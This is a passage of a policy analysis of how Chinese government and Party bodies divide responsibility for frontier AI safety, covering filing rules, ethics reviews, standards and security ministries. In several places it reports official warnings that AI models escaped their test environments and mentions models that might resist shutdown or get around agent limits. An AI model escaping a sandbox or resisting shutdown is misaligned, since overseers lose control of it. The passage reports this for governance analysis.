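|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that maintains a power company's network | High risk: an essential service | High | Small: one company |
| An office assistant for the public | Low risk: routine work | High | Large: tens of millions of users |
| An unreleased model in its developer's test environment | Low risk: no customers | High | Small: one laboratory |

The agent opinions of May 2026 sort agents only by use. The grading improves on this because the office assistant's intelligence and scale both count towards a higher grade.

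The unreleased model is hard to grade because it scores high only on intelligence, yet the escapes that worried the CAC in 2026 happened during testing. If the three factors count equally, this model gets the lowest grade of the three examples. It would get a high grade only if great intelligence were enough by itself. For frontier risk, how the factors combine therefore matters more than the number of levels.

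In version 1.0, TC260 suggested a more direct solution, which was for China to "register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". This duty could apply to a powerful model before it was offered to the public. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and did not say who would keep the register. The export proposal of October 2026 shows that Chinese ministries are willing to set figures for a model's size and training, at least for trade.

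### What the framework asks of government

The framework assigns work to government in general rather than to any particular agency. In version 1.0, most governance measures begin with "we should", and "we" could mean any part of the state or the industry. Service providers should report incidents to the "competent authorities", which the text does not name. Version 1.0 also calls for emergency plans and drills without specifying who should organise them.

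Version 3.0 divides the work a little more clearly. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, government bodies should improve the rules, complete the system of standards and strengthen monitoring and assessment. Companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement. This division makes sense for routine faults, which the developer is usually best placed to fix, but it does not settle which regulator should step in when a developer fails to contain a dangerous model.

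Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, said in the same report that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review some cases and carry out spot checks. The tests would change as the technology did. If regulators applied this arrangement to dangerous abilities, it would go well beyond the question banks used for filing.

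Wang Zhiwei, an official at the other named drafting body, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. All three tests are more basic than testing whether a model can help build a weapon or escape from a sandbox. His remarks suggest that the system of outside checks is still mostly a plan.

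### From framework to binding standard

Ideas in the framework can quickly become binding requirements. In September 2024, TC260 called for standards on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and a year later companies had to label their output. The CAC had good reason to move quickly, because labelling serves its long-standing aim of controlling what circulates online.

Coverage of frontier risks has progressed more slowly. Official plans for AI standards explicitly mentioned these risks in early 2025, as Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. But according to a later issue, a leading standards body mentioned them only briefly in its guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents, published later that year. The filing standard left out the "long-term risks" that its predecessor had mentioned. In these cases, the closer a text came to what companies have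 to do, the less it covered frontier risks, if it covered them at all.

The planned standard on agent safety could break this pattern because it would be mandatory. Companies would have to meet its technical requirements whether or not a regulator used them in an approval process. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, Outlook India reported. China already has a guidance document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, which OhmyNews describes as a foundation for the agent controls in version 3.0. Drafting of the new standard is under way, but it is not yet clear who is doing it or when they will finish.

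The standard's value for frontier safety will depend on what it measures. The easiest requirements to write would come from the agent appendix: a unique identity, limited permissions, human approval for risky actions and a working off switch. An inspector could check most of these from a company's records and settings. A standard aimed at loss of control would also need tests in which a capable agent tries to get around those limits. Such tests are harder to specify and go out of date as models improve.

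Standards can also start in industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that industry bodies can bring together users and security firms to write a group standard, which may later become an industry or national one. This route can be quick, but it tends to address problems that companies already face, which are unlikely to include weapons misuse.

### Is the framework China's official position?

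The case for treating the framework as official is strong. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, a US research institute that studies AI risk. Two months later, TC260 listed the same four elements in the same order in the principle on loss of control in version 3.0 of the framework. On 15 September, the day after that version's release, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when journalists asked about American warnings that AI could destroy humanity, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

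State media go further and name the government as the author. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), a report for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, credits the Chinese government with drafting version 2.0. The editor's note to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the government issued version 3.0. Both overstate the document's rank, since TC260 issued it. The drafters say in the preface that it aims to build a practical consensus on preventing and managing AI risks.

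That consensus is not complete. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The framework also covers bias, personal data, illegal content, foreign export controls and much else, and it does not put frontier risks above the rest. The export-control clause, which OhmyNews singles out as the most notable in version 3.0, is nearly the same as one TC260 included in 2024.

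The weight the text deserves also depends on its intended audience, because a text written for Chinese regulators and developers is better evidence of future policy than one written for foreign diplomats. Each version has an official English translation, and Guo's use of the latest one shows its diplomatic value, but Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be aimed mainly at readers in China. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event, although talks between Xi and the US president were due later that month.

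Wen said on state television that the framework is guidance, not compulsory law, but that a regulator can use it as a ruler to measure a company. This gives cautious companies a reason to follow it, especially those that will need the CAC's approval later. The framework doesn't give the CAC a new power, though. To punish a developer that ignored the passages on weapons or loss of control, the agency would have to show that the developer had also broken a law or a binding rule.

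## What do the planning, industry and science ministries do?

The CAC's filing system applies when a company wants to offer a model to the public. Three other agencies have more influence over the earlier stages, when developers raise money, find computing power and train their models. The NDRC plans the economy, MIIT oversees industry and MOST guides research. Most of their work on AI aims to promote it. Their most direct safety tool is an ethics review of AI research, which can apply long before a company releases a model.

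### The NDRC as coordinator

Before 2023, the NDRC's AI work focused mainly on computing capacity, first through the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" data-centre programme and later through a national computing network, according to Sheehan. The evidence for its wider role in coordinating AI policy varies in quality.

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| Second-listed signatory on key AI rules since mid-2023 | Documented in the published rules |
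| Lead on the "AI+" plan | Public role |
| Coordinator of AI policy across the ministries | Reported by analysts; never announced |
| Host of an office for AI, under NDRC vice-chair Huang Ru | Reported by Asia Society, which cites no document |
| A vice-chair leads a working group on AI from across government | Hearsay, which Sheehan could not confirm |

The NDRC signed the rules, which shows that it approved them and probably had a say in drafting them. Xinhua listed it after the CAC and before MIIT on the agent opinions of May 2026. But a signature doesn't show that an agency settled disputes among the others.

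The "AI+" plan is better evidence of coordination. According to CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), it aims to speed up AI adoption in almost every industry between 2025 and 2035. The NDRC leads the work and coordinates the other agencies. The plan particularly emphasizes open-source AI, but TC260 has since warned that nobody can repair every copy of an open model. Because the NDRC is responsible for rapid adoption, it has little reason to press that warning on the other agencies.

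Analysts' reports of a broader role for the NDRC are plausible. Singer and Sheehan state that the Party empowered it to align innovation policy with development goals and with international trends in AI governance. Sheehan is more cautious about the coordinating role in his later guide, and because he co-wrote the earlier paper, the two publications are not independent evidence. Asia Society adds some support by describing the NDRC as an emerging coordination platform that seems to borrow staff from other ministries for temporary task forces.

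The NDRC has enough political influence for such a role. It has considerable power over funding, and its current head, Zheng Shanjie, is a protégé of Vice Premier He Lifeng, who used to run it. It also oversees the National Data Administration, which took over some of the CAC's work on data in 2023. Sheehan was told that CnAISDA, the association of AI safety institutions, is also under the NDRC.

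None of this amounts to responsibility for frontier risk. Asia Society finds that the NDRC is not primarily a technical agency and concentrates on data centres and industrial policy. If the reports are right, the NDRC could bring the ministries together to discuss a dangerous model, but it would still need someone else to tell it that the model was dangerous.

### MIIT's standards

MIIT deals mainly with the use of AI in industry. It also does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules through its subordinate bodies, including CAICT, which tests models.

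In December 2024 MIIT set up its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1. The committee writes industry standards on subjects including model testing, large models and AI risk. Under China's standardisation law, industry standards are only recommendations. The CAC applies TC260's standards in its filing process, so TC260 matters more to a company about to launch a chatbot. MIIT's committee could matter more for AI in factories, telecoms networks and other industrial settings, where the ministry already supervises the companies.

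In April 2025, the China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank affiliated with MIIT, named loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI in its report *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*. The other four were violations of individual rights, discrimination, harm to society and problems of responsibility. MIIT had a chance to act on this list when it took the lead on ethics review.

### How an AI ethics review works

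Two sets of rules govern ethics review. MOST and nine other bodies issued general rules for all the sciences in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). MIIT then led the drafting of special measures for AI. The bulletin *警钟长鸣*, which reprints the Chinese text, dates them to 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that MIIT announced them on 3 April as the joint work of ten departments. The 2023 rules apply to anything the AI measures don't cover.

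The AI measures cover research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, whether or not the developer plans a public service. Their main advantage for frontier safety is that a company training a powerful model only for its own use may need an ethics review, even though it would not have to file the model with the CAC.

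Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which translates the measures, and the 2023 rules together give the following procedure:

1. The project leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee. If there is no committee, or it lacks the necessary expertise, an outside "service centre" does the review. The application describes the algorithms, data, tests and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
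2. The reviewers choose a procedure. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. Other projects normally go to a full meeting.
3. At least five committee members attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or reject it.
4. If the project is on a special list, a separate panel of at least five experts re-examines the committee's opinion. The panel also has 30 days and needs a two-thirds majority.
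5. The committee makes the final decision in line with the panel's opinion. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee.
6. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year as a rule, or every six months if they are on the special list. The project leader must promptly report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or end the project.

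Geopolitechs compares this to the regulation of medicines. The paperwork and continuing checks are similar, but a drug company does not choose its own regulator. Here, the organisation sets up its own ethics committee and provides the committee's staff, offices and budget. The 2023 rules require at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and the organisation must let the committee work independently. Even so, a committee that halted an expensive training run would be acting against the company that funds it.

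The committee considers six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Controllability is the most relevant to frontier risk. It covers whether the system remains reliable in extreme situations, whether users can steer it and intervene, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. A determined committee could use these questions to demand proof that a model won't resist being shut down. But the measures don't require any test for that, and they don't require the committee to consider whether the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

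The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), gives more ordinary harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, as examples of growing risks. Political control is also part of the measures' purpose. In *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET's translation of the draft, the translators describe the review as a check that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the social order under the Party.

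The review system is also new, and in May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones to work out how the reviews should run. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites discrimination and emotional dependence as reasons for the pilot.

### Which projects need a second review?

The list of projects that need the expert panel has three entries:

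- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health.

The entry therefore covers highly autonomous systems only for certain uses, and it predates today's agents. All three entries come from MOST's 2023 list, which also included research on synthetic species and on human stem cells in animal embryos.

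An AI system that ran a chemical plant without human approval would clearly need the second review. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify, because its developer may not have a particular use in mind during training. Geopolitechs translates *anquan* in this entry as "safety". An agent built to search networks for weaknesses might need the review if reviewers took the word to include cybersecurity, but might not if they took it to mean only physical safety. Under the 2023 rules, the developer's own committee first judges whether a project belongs on the list.

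Most frontier chatbots would probably qualify under the entry on public opinion instead, since the same concern triggers the CAC's filing duty. But Article 26 of the AI measures lets a project skip the expert panel if it already goes through registration, filing or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic content. The exemption applies only if that process also checks compliance with ethical requirements. MIIT says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

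The exemption could remove the expert panel's review, which is more useful for frontier safety than filing. The panel must include specialists in the relevant technology, and it can call in the developer's scientists to explain their work. The filing tests don't cover loss of control or weapons misuse. If officials accept filing as a substitute, a highly capable public model could avoid the panel's review while a narrower industrial system would still need it. The developer's own committee would still have to review both systems.

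The panel reviews the committee's opinion, and neither set of rules requires it to test the model. It must also consider the needs of technological development when it judges whether that opinion was reasonable. Central state-owned companies and institutions apply to the ministry responsible for them, but other developers apply to their provincial authorities. A private company such as DeepSeek would therefore normally face a panel organised by provincial authorities, who may be eager to keep a successful AI company in their province.

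MIIT and MOST could improve the list without a new law, because the measures let them revise it with other departments as needed. They could add, for example, models trained above a set amount of computing power or models with strong hacking abilities. MOST already helped propose such criteria in the export-control draft of October 2026. The exemption for filed models would also need to change, or the largest public models might still avoid the panel.

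### MOST after the 2023 reorganisation

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was probably the main author of the 2017 AI development plan and certainly led its implementation, according to Sheehan. It also supported the expert committees that wrote China's first principles for governing AI.

One of those committees published ethical norms as guidance for developers in September 2021. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) sets out six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. One of the six is to ensure that AI is "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), a phrase that also appears among the principles of the 2026 ethics measures. Sheehan finds that the committees' work also influenced the language of China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

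The 2023 reorganisation moved MOST closer to the Party by making it the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Its minister, Yin Hejun, became the office's director. The ministry gave up some minor duties and concentrated on research strategy, planning and reform. People in China have described the new MOST to Sheehan as their country's version of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the US president. He doubts the parallel is exact, partly because MOST has a more direct role in distributing research money.

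MOST's advisory role may be its most important contribution to frontier safety. Its scientists and officials can tell the leadership where AI is heading, including whether loss of control is becoming a realistic danger. The commission's chair, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group, so a warning from MOST can reach the top leadership quickly. The commission also approved the 2023 ethics rules before MOST issued them with nine other bodies, including the military's science and technology commission.

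MOST still supervises research ethics across all fields, while MIIT leads on AI. MOST also runs the national register of ethics reviews and shares the AI entries with the other ministries. An organisation must register each project on the special list within 30 days of approval and report on those projects by 31 March each year. The register would give Beijing a useful overview of highly autonomous systems if developers classified their projects honestly, but projects appear in it only after the committee has approved them.

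MOST also has influence through its funding. It is a key funder of major national projects, so it could pay for research on controlling advanced models or make safety work a condition of its grants. Having this power does not mean MOST has used it on a large scale. Its conditions would also matter less to private developers that pay for their own research.

### Who could stop a dangerous training run?

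If a private company's model begins to break out of its test environment during training, the company's ethics committee, or the service centre that reviewed the project, has the clearest authority to suspend or end the work. Neither the 2023 rules nor the AI measures expressly give a ministry that power.

MIIT's duty to coordinate "emergency" ethics reviews would not help much. These reviews are meant to get research a quick approval decision during a public emergency, usually within 72 hours, and the measures don't describe them as a way for the government to intervene in a project.

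If the company hid the problem, an employee could report it to the local authorities or the responsible ministry. The 2023 rules make an organisation responsible for investigating its own violations first. When the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the department above it investigates instead. A private company usually has no such department, so its case would go to the provincial science authority. Ministries can organise investigations into major cases, but the rules do not define "major" or set a deadline for ministries to step in.

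Any order to stop would have to rest on a law. The AI measures refer violations to four laws, covering cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The law on scientific progress fits best. Article 98 in China Daily's English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), commits the state to improving the governance of scientific ethics. The sanctions are in Article 112, which lets the relevant authorities order an organisation to correct research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics. They can terminate the research if it received public money.

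MOST therefore has a fairly strong legal case for stopping a dangerous run at a laboratory it funds, and its own procedures support this. Its *科学技术部行政处罚实施办法* (2023) lists the science law and the Biosecurity Law among the statutes under which the ministry may impose penalties. Its *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2020, revised 2026) covers violations by companies that do research as well as by universities and institutes.

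The case is weaker for a company that pays for its own training. An order to "correct" the research could reasonably include halting it, but Article 112 mentions termination only for research with public funding or illegal gains. Officials would also have to show that the run endangered the public or broke ethical rules. That would be easier if the company had started without approval or exceeded what its committee approved, since the 2023 rules list both as violations. It would be harder if the committee had approved the run and the danger appeared later.

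MIIT could rely on the same article as the ministry in charge of AI ethics, and it knows the industry better than MOST does. The NDRC has no comparable legal basis. It could make funding or state-run computing capacity harder to obtain, but this would more likely delay a company's next model than stop one already in training. Neither the science law nor the ethics measures settle whether MIIT, MOST or a provincial authority should act first, so in an emergency the three might have to decide that while the model was still running.

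## What part do the Party's commissions and the security ministries play?

If MIIT, MOST and a provincial authority disagree about who should deal with a dangerous model, a Party commission could decide for them. Three commissions could claim authority over frontier AI safety.

| Commission | Chair | Office | Known position or decision on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi, according to Sheehan | CAC | Its office warned in September 2026 about models escaping from tests |
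| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | MOST | Approved the 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science |
| Central National Security Commission | Xi Jinping | Its own office, with little public presence | Called in May 2023 for better security governance of AI |

### The three commissions

Cai Qi is probably the most important official in this group after Xi. He ranks fifth in the Politburo Standing Committee and runs the Party's General Office, which makes him Xi's chief of staff. Sheehan writes that Cai now chairs the cyberspace commission, which Xi used to chair. This is consistent with Asia Society, which mentions Cai's "positions" in the cyberspace and national security commissions but doesn't give his titles.

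Zhuang Rongwen, who serves under Cai, has led the CAC since 2018 and also directs the commission's office. Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai oversees the whole cyberspace system. Cai's oversight also reinforces the CAC's link to propaganda work, because he is one of the main enforcers of ideological discipline.

The commission's office has spoken publicly about loss of control. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong warned about models that had escaped from test environments. English-language reports attributed the warning to the CAC, the office's other name, which makes it look like a statement from an ordinary regulator. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same press conference, gives her title at the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so the warning came from the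 Party body's own staff. This does not show that the commission's members had discussed the incidents or agreed on a response.

The science commission deals mostly with development. Asia Society describes it as a strategic coordinator that helps steer major state-backed programmes in AI, semiconductors and data infrastructure. It also identifies successful local policy experiments and spreads them through MOST and the Party's provincial science committees. Still, its approval of the ethics rules is the most concrete decision on this list, although it predates today's agents.

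The national security commission has the broadest remit of the three, and Xi chairs it himself. The official readout of its May 2023 meeting lists Cai as a vice-chair, along with Premier Li Qiang and Zhao Leji, the head of the national legislature. There, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the commission called for efforts to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The readout put this next to a call to safeguard political security and did not mention weapons or loss of control. This puts AI on the national security agenda, but the phrase could refer to little more than data leaks and hostile propaganda.

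### What the leadership has asked for

Directions from the top have become more detailed since 2024.

| Text | Main wording on AI safety |
|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | "Institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Improve "systems and mechanisms for AI regulation"; build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
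| Party proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Strengthen AI governance; build national security capacity in AI and other emerging fields |
| Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Ensure that AI always remains under human control |

None of these passages names a responsible body. The Third Plenum's clause on AI comes closest, because it shares a sentence with a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system, which is the CAC's field. That favours the CAC over MOST or the NDRC, but the police and MIIT also have cybersecurity duties, so the wording is weak evidence for any one of them.

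The Politburo, the Party's leading group of about two dozen officials, holds regular study sessions at which Xi sets out his views on a subject. At the April 2025 session on AI, he said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also unprecedented risks and challenges, as quoted in Zhang Xin's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He also told officials to improve the "systems and mechanisms" (体制机制) for regulating AI, a phrase that in Party documents usually covers both how agencies divide their work and the rules they apply. So Xi was probably acknowledging that the division of work on AI was unfinished, but he did not say how to complete it.

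The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) treat AI both as a technology to spread through the economy and as a field of national security. The NDRC, which leads the "AI+" programme, can cite the economic passage to support its role. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has relied on the security passage. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reports that he presented better AI governance as a way of carrying out the plan's reforms to the national security system.

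Xi's July 2026 speech addressed loss of control most directly. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the speech, quotes him as saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly China must improve its measures against loss of control. As evidence of progress, the commentary lists the amended Cybersecurity Law, the rules on synthetic content and generative AI, and standards on AI ethics. It credits all of these to "China" and names no agency, so it doesn't identify who must improve the measures.

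Some of the language is also older than the present concern about frontier AI. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (People's Daily, June 2026) called AI a "key variable" for national security and supported this with Xi's instruction to study and prevent the potential risks of AI development. Xi gave that instruction at a Politburo session in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT. When a leader repeats such a phrase, it shows that the subject still matters to him, but it is poor evidence of a new policy or division of work.

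### The Ministry of State Security and Chen Yixin's article

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main intelligence service and also works against foreign spies at home. Its clearest public statement on AI is an article Chen published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC. *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, calls the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers.

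Chen listed six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints in Chinese:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen noted that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI is speeding up the search for software flaws and the writing of malicious code. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as landmarks, and said some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk and chain them into complex attacks.
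3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather data, while Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products. Open-source agents such as the popular "lobster" tools can let outsiders take control of a user's device.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Countries that lead in AI use export restrictions, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and contaminated data can amplify prejudice, automated decisions blur responsibility, and law often lags behind the technology.
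6. **War.** AI is changing how armed forces gather intelligence, choose targets and make decisions.

Chen's six risks do not include loss of control or help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The introduction to an English translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, mentions a warning that AI can be used to create weapons, but in Chen's list this applies to malicious software and the battlefield. Only his second risk clearly falls within frontier risk. Even there, he describes fully automatic attacks, with AI fighting AI, as something that countries and organisations do to one another, and does not discuss an agent that starts an attack without instructions.

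Yet Wang and TC260 both raised escapes from test environments in the same fortnight. All three statements are connected to the CAC, whose magazine published Chen's article. The party-state evidently either had no agreed list of the main dangers or did not require senior officials to follow one.

Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report, contrasts Chen's concerns with the American debate, which has focused on AI escaping human control or threatening humanity. In the same report, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concludes that Beijing treats AI safety talks as adversarial rather than as a shared humanitarian task. The Business Times similarly finds that Chen views the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between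 states.

These readings fit the article, but Gao's conclusion about Beijing as a whole goes beyond the evidence. An intelligence minister would naturally write mostly about foreign enemies, and Xi had spoken two months earlier of keeping AI under human control. The article is good evidence of how the MSS understands its job, but weaker evidence of what the leadership thinks about the dangers the article leaves out.

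### Chen's risk control system

Chen's proposals could still matter for frontier safety, because some of them would apply to any serious risk. He called on China to speed up work on "a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks", in Cowhig's translation. The summaries by UDN and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describe its main parts:

- overall leadership by the Party, including the principles that the Party manages the internet and manages data;
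- a mechanism for cooperation across fields and government departments;
- a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, with regular guidance on how to prevent them;
- stronger security reviews;
- specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight.

A law that covered research and development could apply to models that never go through the CAC's filing process. It could require developers to report dangerous abilities to a regulator during training and give that regulator the power to stop the work. Chen's call for legislation doesn't commit the legislature to these measures, and a law could equally focus on data leaks and foreign products.

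If the supervision platform tracked deepfakes and network attacks, it would help the MSS with the risks on Chen's list. To give early warning of loss of control, it would also need information from inside AI companies, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests and records of what agents did during them. Neither UDN nor China Daily reports who would run the platform or what information companies would have to send it.

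The cooperation mechanism has the same problem. Chen wants departments to work as a combined force, but someone has to call the meetings and settle disagreements. His own ministry could claim that role on security grounds, as could the CAC, which published the article, or the NDRC, which already coordinates the "AI+" plan. By putting Party leadership first, Chen implies that a body above the ministries should decide, but the two summaries do not specify which commission.

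Sheehan reports that the MSS also takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities, and Asia Society counts it among the centres of strong cyber expertise. This expertise would help it judge whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, but would be less useful for judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The ministry may also have mixed motives. If it found a model in a Chinese laboratory that was good at breaking into networks, it might prefer to keep the model available for its own intelligence work instead of having it shut down.

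### The police

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which co-signs the CAC's AI rules, handles law enforcement. Asia Society traces the ministry's regulatory work to its 11th Bureau, the Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, which supervises companies under a "graded protection" system. Organisations grade each of their networks by the damage a failure would cause, and the more important networks need stronger protection.

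Graded protection helps limit the harm a cyberattack can do to organizations such as hospitals and power companies, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. But the grade depends on the network and its use, so it does not measure what an AI model can do. A developer could protect its servers well and still run a dangerous model on them.

The bureau is paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems and to security risks from deploying them. This overlaps with the CAC's role. The division between the two is clearest after something has gone wrong, when the police can investigate a crime or an intrusion and penalise those responsible. They have no comparable role in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Asia Society also finds that China's technical institutes do not appear to have links to the police that would let them test models under controlled or classified conditions.

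### Does the Party itself own the issue?

Looking for a responsible ministry is arguably a mistake, because in China the Party decides. Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations. Chen, for example, is both minister of state security and secretary of the ministry's Party committee. All the ministries that write AI rules report to a Party commission. If Xi or Cai wanted a developer to stop a training run, the ministries would probably not object that the law was unclear.

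This shows who has the final say, but the Party also ranks above the state in food safety, railways and school textbooks, and China still has agencies with defined duties in each. For frontier AI safety, someone below the top leaders has to watch for dangerous models, judge how serious the danger is and report it to those who can act, because leaders cannot stop a training run they do not know about.

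The commissions' documented work is mostly general. They have approved rules and called for better governance, but none of their decisions described here concerns the danger of a particular model.

That silence is weak evidence, because Party commissions meet in private and publish little about individual cases. One of them could have discussed a dangerous Chinese model without announcing it. Sheehan himself warns that outsiders' accounts of the system's internal politics are partly informed speculation. Still, a developer or provincial official who discovered a serious danger could not learn from the published record which commission would take up the case.

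The cyberspace commission has the best claim to handle frontier cases because its office, which operates as the CAC, already approves or refuses chatbots. A Party body could therefore review a model without any new institution. If the CAC added tests for dangerous abilities to its filing process, the commission would have a working procedure for these cases, and Cai could overrule other agencies when necessary.

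For now, a serious case could reach senior leaders by several routes. A model that escaped during testing might come to Cai's attention through the CAC, Ding's through MOST, or the national security commission's through the MSS. The NDRC can also report through the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs and whose office Vice Premier He Lifeng runs. Cai's positions in two of these commissions may help him combine reports from the regulator and the security services. But Ding also sits on the Standing Committee and oversees the technology programmes that a shutdown might damage. If he and Cai disagreed, Xi would probably have to decide, and he would depend on whichever agency had managed to explain the danger to him.

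## Is the China AI Safety and Development Association an AI safety institute?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, which are government-backed organisations that work to reduce risks from AI. It represents China in talks with them. The British and American institutes test advanced models themselves, but CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions and does not test models in its own name.

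### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of countries agreed to build a network of them. China attended but was not part of that group. According to Sheehan, China did not want to be left out, and foreign policy contacts told it that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation.

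*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the first public sign of some Chinese scientists' interest in a national AI safety institute to a June 2024 conference in Beijing, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. After the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight a month later, some observers expected an institute to follow.

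Several groups then tried to claim the role. New safety institutes opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese national institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who runs the Beijing institute, showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a Chinese research network as roughly equivalent to a national institute. Sheehan was told that different parts of the government bureaucracy competed to own the new body. Foreign researchers had to look for substitutes, and *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the US think tank IAPS, discussed bodies such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

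The contest was still unsettled in November 2024, when the international network held its first meeting in San Francisco. China was not among the ten members, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) records three explanations for China's absence that observers gave in private: the Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. Sheehan's account of a debate that lasted through the autumn supports the first explanation but does not rule out the other two.

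CnAISDA's website was online a few days before the Paris AI Action Summit, and the association launched at an official side event of the summit on 11 February 2025. Academics led the event. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor, chaired it and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). This is the founders' own account, since I-AIIG is Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the government delegation to the summit, but Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, written by an attendee, describes the delegation as low-key.

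### Members and leading figures

The eight members are of three kinds:

- **Universities:** Tsinghua University and Peking University.
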